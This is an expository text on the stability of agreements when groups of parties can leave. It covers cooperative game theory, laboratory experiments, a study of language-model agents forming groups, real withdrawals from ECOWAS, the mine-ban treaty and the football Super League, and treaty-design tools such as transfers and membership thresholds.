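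After eight, the next numbers of parties at which everyone cooperates are 13 and 20. Five parties all cooperate but six don't, because if one of the six leaves, the other five still have a stable agreement and the party that left can rely on their efforts. If one of five leaves, the remaining four have no stable agreement, so leaving is riskier. A smaller agreement that would survive on its own can therefore make a larger one harder to sustain.

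The exact numbers depend on identical parties and a particular cost formula, so they don't show how many countries should sign a real treaty. Ray and Vohra prove more generally that when full cooperation fails, the largest group still contains more than half the parties, and no two groups are the same size. At most seven groups can form among 100 parties. With this cost formula, the parties together always get more than a third of what full cooperation would give them. This prediction is much less bleak than the internal test's, under which 100 parties never get beyond an agreement among three.

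The model also relies on departures being irreversible. When one of four parties leaves, it gets 9.5 and the others get 5.5 each, for a total of 26, whereas all four together could have 32. The three could offer the fourth 14 to come back and still keep 6 each, so everyone would gain. But they can't prevent the departure by making this offer in advance, because each of the four would then want to be the one that receives 14. Ray and Vohra suggest that commitments are hardest to reverse when they involve physical investment. For example, a region that has built factories without pollution controls may find it too expensive to rebuild them.

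In the four-party case, everyone knows all the payoffs and any group can bind its members, but each party would still rather stay outside an agreement among the other three. The parties may therefore fail to achieve every possible gain, contrary to the idea, associated with Ronald Coase and shared by many economists, that they will do so if they have full information and can sign binding contracts.

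### Looking ahead to the final outcome

John Harsanyi proposed in 1974 that a coalition should judge a move by the final outcome it leads to, not by its immediate result. According to the 2013 survey by Ray and Vohra, Michael Chwe formalized this idea in 1994. A coalition has a *farsighted objection* to an outcome if it can start a chain of moves that ends in an outcome it prefers. Each coalition that moves later in the chain must also prefer the final outcome to the one it moves away from.

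Foresight can make a party leave an outcome that otherwise looks stable. In one of the survey's examples, two parties start with a payoff of 1 each. Only the first can move them to an outcome that gives both 0, and only the second can then move them to one that gives both 10. If the first party considers only its next payoff, it stays where it is. If it looks ahead, it moves to 0 because it knows the second party will then move them both to 10.

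A party may also decide to stay because it foresees how the others would react if it left. Suppose three firms face the same cost and price as the two in the earlier example. A cartel of all three earns 12 per firm. If one leaves and the other two continue together, the leaver gets 16 and the others get 8 each. But those two would get 9 each if they also separated, so one of them breaks up the pair. The first firm ends up with 9, less than the 12 it had in the cartel. The gamma assumption is a correct prediction here because the remaining firms gain by separating. In the five-party game, however, the remaining four would lose half of their payoff if they separated completely.

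An objection is convincing only if the outcome it finally leads to will last. In a *farsighted stable set* of outcomes, no farsighted objection leads from one member to another, and every outcome outside the set has a farsighted objection that ends inside it. Chwe's *largest consistent set* is a more cautious way to rule outcomes out. An outcome stays in the set if every departure from it might lead to an outcome in the set that at least one of the deviators does not prefer to the original.

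Foresight works well in games where groups can only split up. Each chain must end when every party is alone, so we can work backwards from that point, as in the bargaining model. When groups can also merge, the chains may have no natural end. Farsighted objections also allow a coalition to be too optimistic, since they require only one favourable chain, even if the other parties could equally well respond in a way that leaves the coalition worse off.

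*An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (Chander, 2015) gives an example with two factories whose smoke harms a laundry. The three firms can earn $40,000 together, and one proposal gives the laundry $25,000, factory 2 $9,750 and factory 1 $5,250. The laundry and factory 2 could earn $36,000 without factory 1, so they might leave and take $26,000 and $10,000. But factory 1 could then attract factory 2 by offering it $11,000 of the $15,000 that the two factories can earn together. The laundry would be left alone with $24,000, less than the $25,000 in the proposal, so it has reason to hesitate to leave.

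The core of this game is empty, because the amounts the three pairs can earn add up to $82,000, more than twice the $40,000 that all three parties can earn together. Chander finds that the older definitions of stability based on foresight help little in such cases. When the core is empty, any single division that gives every party more than its solo value is a stable set by Harsanyi's definition, and Chwe's set includes all of these divisions. Foresight might explain why an agreement survives, but under these definitions the same explanation applies to almost every agreement.

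### Binding agreements inside separate groups

In their 1997 paper, Ray and Vohra assume that after a group leaves the negotiation among all the parties, any group can split again, but separate groups can't reunite. The members of each group can make binding agreements with one another but have no agreement with the other groups, so each group chooses its best response to what the others are doing.

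An *equilibrium binding agreement* is a set of actions that no group can profitably upset by leaving, given that the outcome after it leaves must also be an equilibrium binding agreement. The definition starts with every party acting alone, where only Nash equilibria can qualify. It then considers arrangements with larger groups, until all the parties are in one group. At each stage, the results from earlier stages determine which departures lead to a lasting outcome. If a departure requires others to leave too, they must have a reason to leave.

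Like the coalition-proof test, the definition of an equilibrium binding agreement starts with smaller groups and works up to larger ones. But under this definition, a party that deviates has broken off negotiations, and everyone else can respond. As a result, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium binding agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, although the only coalition-proof outcome is mutual defection.

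With three or more parties, even binding agreements may not lead to an efficient result. Ray and Vohra construct a game in which three parties get 2.6 each if they act separately. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3.7 and the others get 2.7 each. Those two have no reason to separate, since each would then get only 2.6. Whatever the three agree to do together, at least one gets less than 3.7 and prefers to leave. Full agreement therefore fails, even though, whichever one leaves, all three would prefer some joint plan to the result.

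The result can again depend on the number of parties. Ray and Vohra calculated the outcomes for up to nine competing firms like those in the cartel example. With five to eight firms, every equilibrium is inefficient, while with any other number up to nine, an efficient agreement is possible. Under this definition, the full agreement survives in the five-party effort game with equal shares, because a party that leaves gains only if the other four stay together, and they don't. With six parties, the full agreement fails because the five left behind would stay together.

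### When forming a group harms outsiders

In the examples so far, cooperation by some parties has helped the rest. Outsiders enjoy cleaner air without paying for it, and firms outside a cartel benefit from its higher prices. In such games, a party often does best by staying out alone while everyone else cooperates. In the five-party game, a single leaver is therefore a greater danger to the agreement than a larger group, which would have to do more of the work itself and would have fewer others to rely on.

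Other groups harm the parties outside them. Examples in Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey include customs unions, whose members trade freely with each other and charge tariffs on imports from elsewhere, and coalitions that spend resources fighting over a prize. Suppose five parties can share a prize of 100 peacefully and get 20 each. If they divide into rival groups, the conflict destroys 10, and the groups split the remaining 90 in proportion to the squares of their sizes. A group of three facing a pair gets nine-thirteenths of the 90.

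| Parties that leave together | Each leaver gets if the others separate | Each leaver gets if the others stay together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

A party that leaves alone always loses here, so the agreement passes any test limited to solo departures. But a group of three or four gains by leaving, whatever the others do. Dividing the 100 differently would not prevent this, because under any division some three parties get 60 or less between them, and they could get at least 62.3 by leaving.

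The gamma assumption is that the remaining parties separate after a group leaves. When cooperation helps outsiders, this makes leaving look worse, because a leaver does best if the others stay together. In this game cooperation harms outsiders, so the assumption makes leaving look better. Each member of a pair that left the peaceful agreement would gain 5.7 if the other three separated, but lose 6.2 if they stayed together. The three have good reason to stay together, because each would then get 20.8 instead of 12.9.

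Groups can also be a greater danger than single parties when there are no externalities, as in the three-firm game. In all these games, a party needs partners to benefit from leaving. But in the effort game, a party could leave alone and benefit from everyone else's cooperation.

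## What happens in experiments and in practice when groups can leave?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so we can work out beforehand which agreements pass each test and then watch what people do. With treaties and other real agreements, we see who left but have to infer what leaving was worth to them.

### When two of three people can gain together

Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014), in *Whom are you talking with?*, built an experiment around a case where the solo test and the group test disagree. Three people each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

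| What the three choose | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | €8 each |
| One defects | Nothing for anyone |
| Two defect | €16 each, nothing for the third |
| All defect | €4 each |

Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who defects alone gives up €8 and gets nothing. But any two people can double their money by defecting together, and neither would then want to switch back, so cooperation is not coalition-proof. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is for all three to defect.

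The 210 subjects, in Berlin, played eight rounds, each time in a different group of three. Each subject played under one of four rules: no messages, public messages that both partners saw, private messages to one partner at a time, or both public and private messages. Where messages were allowed, subjects could first announce what they intended to do, but they didn't have to follow through.

With public messages alone, more than half of the groups cooperated, with the share rising from 50% in the first three rounds to 63% in the last two. Cooperation almost disappeared when subjects could send private messages, even if they could also send public ones. By the last rounds, everyone defected in more than 80% of those groups. Groups that could not communicate at all had the same outcome, so public messages made cooperation possible and adding private ones removed that benefit.

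When subjects could send only private messages, almost half of their final messages promised cooperation to one partner and told the other to expect defection. When exactly two subjects had privately discussed defecting, they found the third cooperating in 50% to 60% of cases during the first five rounds and in about 40% later. Subjects who had received only promises of cooperation cooperated about 80% of the time at first, but only a little over a third of them did by the end.

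Public promises were not fully reliable either. After the first round, when all three people had publicly announced they would cooperate, they did so about 80% of the time.

The temptation to defect also depends on timing. If the third person could see the other two defect and then respond, that person would do best to defect too, and the pair would get €4 each instead of €8. The cooperative agreement would then pass the alpha and gamma versions of the core test, which let outsiders react. In the experiment, everyone chose at the same time, as in a breakaway that the others discover too late to respond.

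### Does a group act as a group?

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested the earlier game of heads and tails, in which two partners win only if all three choices match. They replaced heads and tails with a circle and a square, and paid the two partners $7.50 each if they won and the third player $15 if they lost. Each of 69 groups played once, after 15 minutes of free conversation by computer, in which subjects could write to one or both of the others. Nobody knew who the others were, so subjects could not credibly promise side payments or punish a partner afterwards.

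The two partners chose the same figure in 59 of the 69 groups. If they had chosen independently, with the same overall frequencies of circles and squares, they would have matched in about 35. The partners won in 31 groups, or 45%. Coordinated play that the third player cannot predict would give them a win rate of 50%, while the game's Nash equilibria give them 25% or 0%.

Moreno and Wooders rejected Nash equilibrium as an explanation, even after allowing for mistakes and for different groups playing different equilibria. They could not reject the coalition-proof equilibrium with coordinated random choices when they assumed that subjects sometimes chose a figure at random by mistake. They estimated that this happened 16% of the time.

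Their transcripts suggest that most failures to match had ordinary causes. In four of the ten cases, one partner seems to have proposed a different figure at the last minute, leaving the other unsure what to do. In three others, a subject chose a figure other than the one agreed. Other subjects played three times with new partners, and they failed to match in only one of the 40 plays in the second and third rounds.

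This is good evidence that people who can talk will use the chance to act jointly. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the two partners always won or lost together and so could not gain by cheating each other. The pair in the Berlin experiment also had no reason to cheat once both had defected. Neither experiment tested a breakaway pair in the situation from the earlier example, where the agreement was worth 5 to each party and each deserter would gain by betraying the other.

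The Berlin game does separate coalition-proofness from the strong Nash test in another way. It has no strong Nash equilibrium, because all three players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation. That switch doesn't count under the coalition-proof test, because a pair would then defect again. When subjects could talk privately, most groups stayed with defection, as the coalition-proof test predicts.

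### Committees with and without a core

In the best-known experiments on the core, committee members vote on proposals, and a majority blocks a decision by voting for another one rather than by leaving. The core is then the set of decisions that no majority would vote to replace.

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) compared this prediction with others from economics, sociology and political science. *Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) describes the design, in which groups of five chose a point on a blackboard. Each member had a favourite point and earned more the closer the final choice was to it. Any member could propose a new point, and voting continued until a majority wanted to stop.

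In one arrangement of the five members, A to E, A's favourite point lies where the line from B's favourite to D's crosses the line from C's to E's. Any move away from this point hurts A. It cannot bring the decision closer to the favourites of both B and D, which are on opposite sides of the point, or to those of both C and E. At most two of the five members gain, so no majority supports the move, and A's favourite point is the core.

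Fiorina and Plott found that the core predicted the results best. Groups finished at or near it, and letting the members talk made little difference. In another arrangement, A's favourite point lay slightly away from the crossing, which left the core empty. In theory, a majority could then overturn any decision, and some theorists expected the results to vary widely. But the groups still finished close to where the core had been.

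One likely reason is that a majority had little to gain by moving the decision again. In the version by Dougherty and colleagues, a member 50 units from the chosen point gains about 7 points, worth 13 cents, when the decision moves one unit closer. Under the definition of the core, any improvement, however small, is reason enough to block. A committee tired of voting may ignore such small gains, much as a coalition may stay if leaving has a small cost. An empty core would matter more if some majority could gain a lot by overturning even the best available decision.

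The size of the payoffs matters even when a core exists. Fiorina and Plott got considerably different results with high and low stakes, and doubted that experiments with little or nothing at stake tell us much about politics. In another set of five-person committees, one alternative could beat every other by majority vote. Subjects chose it more than 90% of the time when their preferences were strong, but less than 51% of the time when their preferences were weak. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, found that the core predicted outcomes relatively accurately even with rewards other than money, so the payoffs do not seem to need to be cash.

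Other experiments have been less favourable to the core. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports that the choices of committees with open discussion did not depend only on whether a core existed. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make several decisions. The choices moved away from the core over time, and whether the core was empty made no noticeable difference. One possible explanation comes from Ali and Liu's theory, in which members who expect to vote together again can support decisions that would not survive if they voted only once.

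Dougherty and colleagues compared rules for ending a vote, using 245 University of Georgia students in 49 committees of five. In some committees a majority decided when to stop, in others voting stopped after 15 minutes, and in the rest a chair decided. The chair was member E, whose favourite point was farthest from the majority-rule core.

A chair who decides when to stop has something like a veto, because no decision is final without the chair's consent. With the first arrangement, this enlarges the core from A's favourite point to the whole line between A's and E's favourite points. With the second, the core was empty and now contains only E's favourite point. Chairs got results closer to what they wanted, and their committees sometimes voted for more than three times as many rounds. But chairs who held out longer than other chairs did not get better results. A small procedural power can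 therefore change which groups can block, even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

### Groups of language-model agents

Guo and colleagues studied six AI agents that had to form groups to answer questions. Two used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents compared their own group with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds.

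There were 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods, two of which were simple baselines. Guo and colleagues also measured how often an agent gave the same answer when they repeated a question.

| Method | Nash-stable groupings | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | – |
| Each agent joins the group with the best immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
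| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% |
| Questions about skills, gaps and coordination costs | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than good judgment. An agent that keeps changing its mind can move back and forth between groups until time runs out. But the quality of the agents' choices rose almost exactly in step with their consistency, so we cannot tell from these data which mattered more. Stability fell as the teams grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

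These percentages cover only single moves, so they do not show how often a grouping would survive a joint departure.

The study's payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the size of its groups. A group's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus a coordination cost that rises with the group's size, and its members split this value equally. With the published scores, an agent alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while an agent in a group of two or more gets at most 0.20. Every agent should therefore prefer to be alone, yet the groups had about two members on average.

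This is possible because the stability check used the agents' stated preferences, not these payoffs. By the payoffs, the only arrangement that passes the solo test is the one in which every agent is alone, and it also passes the group test. To learn whether such agents can organise a breakaway, we would need a game in which pairs gain by leaving a larger group.

### Judging a joint exit from outside

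When several parties leave a real agreement at about the same time, their exit doesn't prove that the agreement was outside the core. Nobody observes the payoffs or what would have happened if only one party had left. A common shock can also cause parties to leave together without coordinating. If a new threat makes membership a disadvantage for five states, all five may leave in the same year even if none of them cares what the others do.

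A joint announcement that parties are leaving an agreement shows that they talked, but not that they needed each other. Better evidence is whether leaving required a partner and what similar parties did alone. Three recent cases differ widely on both points.

### Three Sahel states leave ECOWAS

On 28 January 2024, the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced that they were leaving the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The bloc then had 15 members, which traded under common rules and let one another's citizens travel without visas. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS had closed borders, cut off financial transactions and threatened to use force to restore the elected president. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. In September 2023, the three governments signed a mutual defence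 pact, the Alliance of Sahel States.

The pact promised each government support that it would not have had if it had left alone and faced the other 14 members. Niger already had reason to fear an intervention. Leaving together did less to protect trade, because all three countries are landlocked and rely on their neighbours' ports. They limited the harm to trade by staying in the West African monetary union, through which they share a currency and trade rules with five ECOWAS members.

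Mauritania left ECOWAS by itself in 2000, so a solo exit was possible, but Mauritania has a coast and left under very different conditions. Guinea stayed in ECOWAS even though soldiers took power there in 2021. Its case shows that a coup and a dispute with ECOWAS were not enough to make a government leave.

The other members stayed together and became more conciliatory. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger in February 2024 and sent mediators. When the exit took effect on 29 January 2025, ECOWAS offered the three countries another six months to change their minds, and it continued to recognise their passports and apply its trade rules to their goods. In the terms of the previous section, the remaining members neither separated nor tried to do as much harm as possible.

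The breakaway group held together through its first year outside ECOWAS. The three countries formed a confederation, introduced a common passport and began to set up a joint military force. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a breakaway coalition, because its members replaced part of what they gave up with an arrangement of their own. But they also shared several shocks, including coups, armed insurgencies and sanctions, so we cannot tell whether any of them would eventually have left alone.

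### Five states leave the mine-ban treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, and Finland announced two weeks later that it would prepare to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on the same day in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the exits took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

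These governments clearly coordinated, but the threat they shared could have led each of them to leave separately. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all said they were leaving because the threat had worsened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A state can also lay mines on its own border whether or not its neighbours do the same.

Lithuania's case provides some evidence of what a state faces when it leaves a treaty by itself. In March 2025 it became the first state to leave a similar treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Other members criticised the decision, but Lithuania still left a second treaty together with its neighbours a few months later. The main benefit of leaving together may have been that each government took less of the blame, or that a joint exit showed their allies and Russia that they were united. Neither benefit is easy to measure.

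The shock did not fully determine the decision, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Most other members stayed too. Several governments and humanitarian organisations expressed regret at the exits, but nobody imposed a penalty large enough to reverse them. The five left as they had announced, but this is little evidence about trust within the group, because they had not replaced the treaty with a new agreement that any of them could gain by breaking.

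The core may therefore be the wrong test for this case. If each of the five states preferred to leave regardless of what the others did, the treaty had already failed the Nash test. A joint announcement can make several solo deviations look like a group deviation.

### Twelve football clubs try to form a league

On 18 April 2021, twelve of Europe's richest football clubs (six English, three Spanish and three Italian) announced a Super League to rival the Champions League, the main club competition run by UEFA, European football's governing body. The founders would have permanent places and share €3.5 billion at the start. No club could have done this alone, because a league needs opponents. The Champions League could therefore have been safe against any one club leaving and still vulnerable to these twelve leaving together.

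The plan depended on what outsiders would do. The clubs intended to leave the Champions League but keep playing in their national leagues, which gave them much of their income and local following. UEFA and the national associations threatened to exclude them from all other competitions and to bar their players from national teams. Leading clubs in Germany and France refused to join. English supporters protested in the streets, and the British government said it would consider legislation to stop the plan.

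All six English clubs had announced their withdrawal by the night of 20 April. Atlético Madrid, Inter and AC Milan followed the next day. Only Real Madrid, Barcelona and Juventus continued to defend the project.

The founders had signed contracts with one another, and Real Madrid's president, Florentino Pérez, insisted that these were still binding, but they did not keep the group together. Each departure also made the league less valuable to the remaining clubs, because they would have fewer famous opponents. The collapse resembles Xue's objection to the coalition-proof test, because the pressure that broke up the group came from the parties the founders had left, who could both punish them and take them back.

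The effect of UEFA's threats is hard to separate from that of the supporters' anger. The clubs may also have misjudged their own payoffs. Some owners might never have joined if they had known how their supporters would react. Experimenters rule out this kind of mistake by telling subjects exactly what each outcome is worth.

Part of UEFA's threat also had a weak legal basis. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that the rules UEFA and FIFA, the world football association, used to approve new competitions were unlawful because they lacked clear and fair criteria. But the clubs had to decide within days, and the ruling came more than two and a half years later. A threat with a weak legal basis can still break up a coalition if its members have to decide before a court rules.

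In May 2021, the nine clubs that had withdrawn settled with UEFA. Together they gave €15 million to youth and grassroots football, and each gave up 5% of one season's revenue from UEFA competitions. Each also agreed to pay a €100 million fine if it ever tried to join an unauthorised league again.

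## How can an agreement be designed so that no group gains by leaving?

In 2021, nine football clubs agreed to pay a €100 million fine if they broke away again, which made a second attempt far more expensive. UEFA can hope to collect the fine because the clubs earn much of their money in its competitions. Most agreements between states have nobody to collect such a fine, so their designers have to change what the parties gain by staying or what they can expect after leaving.

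### Side payments that follow costs and benefits

An agreement that is best for the parties together can still be bad for one of them. Suppose three parties each choose an effort q that costs q²/2, as in the five-party game, but value each unit of total effort at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If they act separately, each makes an effort equal to its own value, for a total of 6. Together they value a unit at 6, so under the best agreement each makes an effort of 6. Total effort is then 18, and each party's cost is also 18. Party 1 gets 18 − 18 = 0, although it would get 5.5 without an agreement.

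In the treaty that Chander and Tulkens propose, a transfer rule corrects this. It repays each party its extra cost under the agreement and charges it a share of the total extra cost in proportion to its marginal benefit, which is what one more unit of effort is worth to it. If party i's extra cost is eᵢ and its marginal benefit is bᵢ, it receives

Tᵢ = eᵢ − (bᵢ / Σ bⱼ) × Σ eⱼ,

where the sums run over all parties and a negative Tᵢ is a payment.

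| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without an agreement | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |
| Payoff under the agreement, no transfers | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Extra cost | 17.5 | 16 | 13.5 | 47 |
| Share of the total extra cost | 7.8 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 47 |
| Transfer | +9.7 | +0.3 | −10 | 0 |
| Payoff with transfers | 9.7 | 18.3 | 26 | 54 |

The agreement raises the total payoff by 25. In this example the rule gives one sixth of that gain to party 1, a third to party 2 and half to party 3, so all three do better than they would without an agreement. To check the pairs, we use the gamma assumption that the party left behind does what is best for itself:

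| Pair that leaves | Effort of each member | Effort of the third party | Pair's total after leaving | Pair's total if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 35.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 44.3 |

No pair gains by leaving, so the agreement is in the gamma-core.

The payoff party 1 needs in order to stay depends on what it expects the other two to do if it leaves. It would get 0.5 if they stopped making any effort, 5.5 if they acted separately, and 10.5 if they stayed together. The rule gives it 9.7, so it would gain by leaving if it expected them to stay together. Moving one more unit from party 3 to party 1 makes the payoffs 10.7, 18.3 and 25. Each party then gets more than the 10.5, 18 or 22.5 it would get by leaving while the other two stayed together.

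Transfers cannot always prevent parties from gaining by leaving. In the five-party game, no division keeps everyone in if a party that leaves alone can count on the other four to stay together. Muthoo (2020), in *Cooperation in a State of Anarchy*, finds the same limit in a model where three players produce goods and steal from one another unless they have agreed not to. If the players are identical, and one can do better by leaving and stealing from the other two while those two keep their own truce, no transfers can hold all three together.

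The rule also favours countries that suffer from pollution. A country that pollutes but does not suffer is only repaid its extra cost, so the countries that suffer keep the whole gain. Chander and Tulkens point out that other divisions in the core would give polluters part of it. They also note that a treaty can make the same transfers without cash by giving some countries more tradable emission permits than they need.

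A party can gain by understating how much it benefits. If party 3 claims to value a unit of effort at 2 and the others believe it, the rule sets everyone's effort at 5 and party 3 pays only 2.7. Its true payoff rises from 26 to 29.8, while the other two parties' payoffs fall to 7.9 and 14.8. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge this weakness.

The timing of the payment also affects how much party 1 gains by cheating. If party 3 pays in advance, party 1 can keep the money, cut its effort from 6 to 1 and gain 12.5. If party 3 pays only after checking the effort, party 1 gains just 2.8 by cheating because it loses the transfer. But party 1 then has to trust party 3 to pay.

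The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses half of this rule. In 1990 its members created a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. Richer members contribute according to the United Nations budget scale, which mainly reflects ability to pay rather than benefit. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help.

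### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them. This rule deters a party from staying out only if its signature is needed. In the five-party game, suppose an agreement needs all five signatures and the parties would otherwise act separately. A party that refuses to sign gets 4.5 instead of 12.5, so each has a reason to sign. If the agreement needs only four signatures, four parties sign and get 9 each, but each would rather be the party that stays out, which gets 16.5.

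A high threshold also lets any required party hold up the agreement. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. At the end of 2023, nine of them had either not ratified it or, in Russia's case, withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty was still not in force.

To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The timing suggests that Russia used its position to bargain, but it had other reasons to ratify, including emission permits that it could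 sell.

Clauses that set a minimum number of members usually apply only to a treaty's entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below that minimum, unless its text says otherwise. A group could therefore help bring a treaty into force and later leave without ending it. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, and the treaty continued.

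### Notice periods and clauses that end the agreement

A notice period deters departures that depend on surprise, because it gives the remaining parties time to respond before an exit takes effect. The joint defections in the Berlin experiment, for example, benefited the defectors only because the third person could not respond in time.

A notice period also gives a government time to change its mind, or voters time to replace it. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but could not do so until November 2020, and it rejoined early in 2021 under a new president.

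Neither effect was permanent. In 2003 North Korea resumed its withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained, and the United States left the Paris agreement again in January 2026. A notice period does little when the members leaving do not fear a response. The one-year period in ECOWAS and the six-month period in the mine-ban treaty delayed the exits described earlier but did not stop them.

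A stricter withdrawal clause can lead a state to look for another way out. Under the mine-ban treaty, a state that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing.

A lapse clause ends the agreement for everyone if one party leaves, or if too few remain. This writes the gamma assumption into the treaty. But Barrett's objection still applies, because the remaining parties can sign a new agreement among themselves and may well gain by doing so.

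Side payments may not be enough to keep every member in an agreement. In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. As a side payment, the countries that owned the main breeding islands gave the others a share of the skins. After the first 15 years, any member could end the treaty for all of them with a year's notice. Japan gave notice in 1940, and by 1942 the United States and Canada had made a new agreement.

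The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battle fleets of five powers, had a similar clause. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a weaker treaty. In both cases, Japan left despite the clause, and some of the remaining members made a new agreement. We can't tell how many earlier exits these clauses prevented, though the seal treaty lasted almost thirty years.

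### Benefits that only members receive

Parties have less reason to leave an agreement if they lose something valuable by doing so. Members can therefore discourage leaving by denying outsiders access to markets, technology or money. They cannot use cleaner air this way because outsiders breathe it too.

Such a benefit deters a group only if the group cannot reproduce it. When any pair of the three firms can earn 80, an equal split gives each pair 13.3 less than it could earn by leaving. If every firm also gets a benefit worth 6.7 that exists only while all three cooperate, no pair gains by leaving. These benefits add up to 20, the cost of stability calculated earlier. But if a pair can create the same benefit for its own members, it still gains 13.3 by leaving, and the benefit deters only firms that would leave alone.

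The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals it controls between members and non-members. A country that stayed out alone risked losing access to most of the market, but a large enough group of producers and buyers could have stayed out and traded with each other. The treaty made such a group less likely by taking effect only once its members accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

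Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade restrictions may have helped, but full membership does not show how much, because countries had other reasons to join. Substitutes for the chemicals became cheaper than many had expected, the fund paid developing countries' costs, and a thinner ozone layer threatened people's health everywhere.

### Linking one agreement to another

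An agreement that would not hold by itself can hold if leaving it also means losing a stronger one. Suppose the three firms have a second project that earns 100 if all three take part but only 40 for a pair. A pair that leaves both projects earns 80 from the first and 40 from the second, or 120 in total. If all three firms stay and split the earnings from both projects equally, the pair gets 133.3, so it prefers to stay even though the first project by itself has an empty core.

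Linking projects can also do harm. If a pair could earn 60 in the second project, that project alone would have a core. But a pair could then earn 140 by leaving both projects, and any division of the combined 200 gives at least one pair no more than 133.3. That pair would gain by leaving, so linking would cause the firms to lose the stable agreement they could have had on the second project.

The WTO used linkage when it began in 1995, requiring countries to accept one package of rules on goods, services and intellectual property. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, ended at the close of that year, so a country could not refuse the package and keep its old access to markets. Many developing countries accepted intellectual property rules they had opposed. Linkage deterred countries from picking only the parts they liked, but a large group could still have rejected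 the whole package and traded on its own terms. No such group formed, perhaps because the countries with the largest markets all supported the package.

### How repetition deters a single cheat

Most agreements ask for the same conduct year after year, so the parties can respond next year to cheating this year. In the five-party game, a party that secretly cuts its effort from 5 to 1 raises its payoff from 12.5 to 20.5 for a year. If everyone acts separately from then on, it gets 4.5 a year. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains 8 in the first year and loses 8 in every later year, so it does not benefit from cheating if it values each year at least half as much as the one before.

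The *folk theorem* generalises this. If the parties expect to deal with each other indefinitely, care enough about the future and can see what the others do, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each party gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Many agreements, including wasteful and unfair ones, can therefore survive cheating by a single party, but the theorem does not predict which one the parties will choose.

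Designers can make cheating less tempting by asking each party for less effort. If the five parties agree on an effort of 3 instead of 5, each gets 10.5, which keeps three quarters of the gain from full cooperation. A party then gains only 2 by cheating, and will not cheat if it values each year at least a quarter as much as the one before. Barrett uses a related trade-off to argue that a broad, shallow treaty may be better than a narrow, deep one. Chander and Tulkens consider the trade-off important but doubt that Barrett's model of identical countries can show which kind of treaty is better.

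Repetition works less well when parties cannot see who cheated. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that large groups with only noisy information about each member's conduct cannot cooperate if the information per member is much smaller than the rate at which members discount the future. Adding members without improving inspection can therefore weaken an agreement.

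### How repetition deters a group

The standard folk theorem considers only one party deviating at a time, and so does *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), which extends the theorem to parties that communicate through a network. The paper conjectures that the network would need many more connections to handle several deviations at once, and leaves open whether the deviating parties would share what they know.

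Aumann had addressed groups much earlier, in his work on repeated games. An outcome is *acceptable* if, for every coalition, the other players can prevent its members from all getting more. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) restates his 1959 theorem that such outcomes give the same payoffs as the strong Nash equilibria of the game repeated forever. In 1961, Aumann matched these payoffs with the beta-core of the single game.

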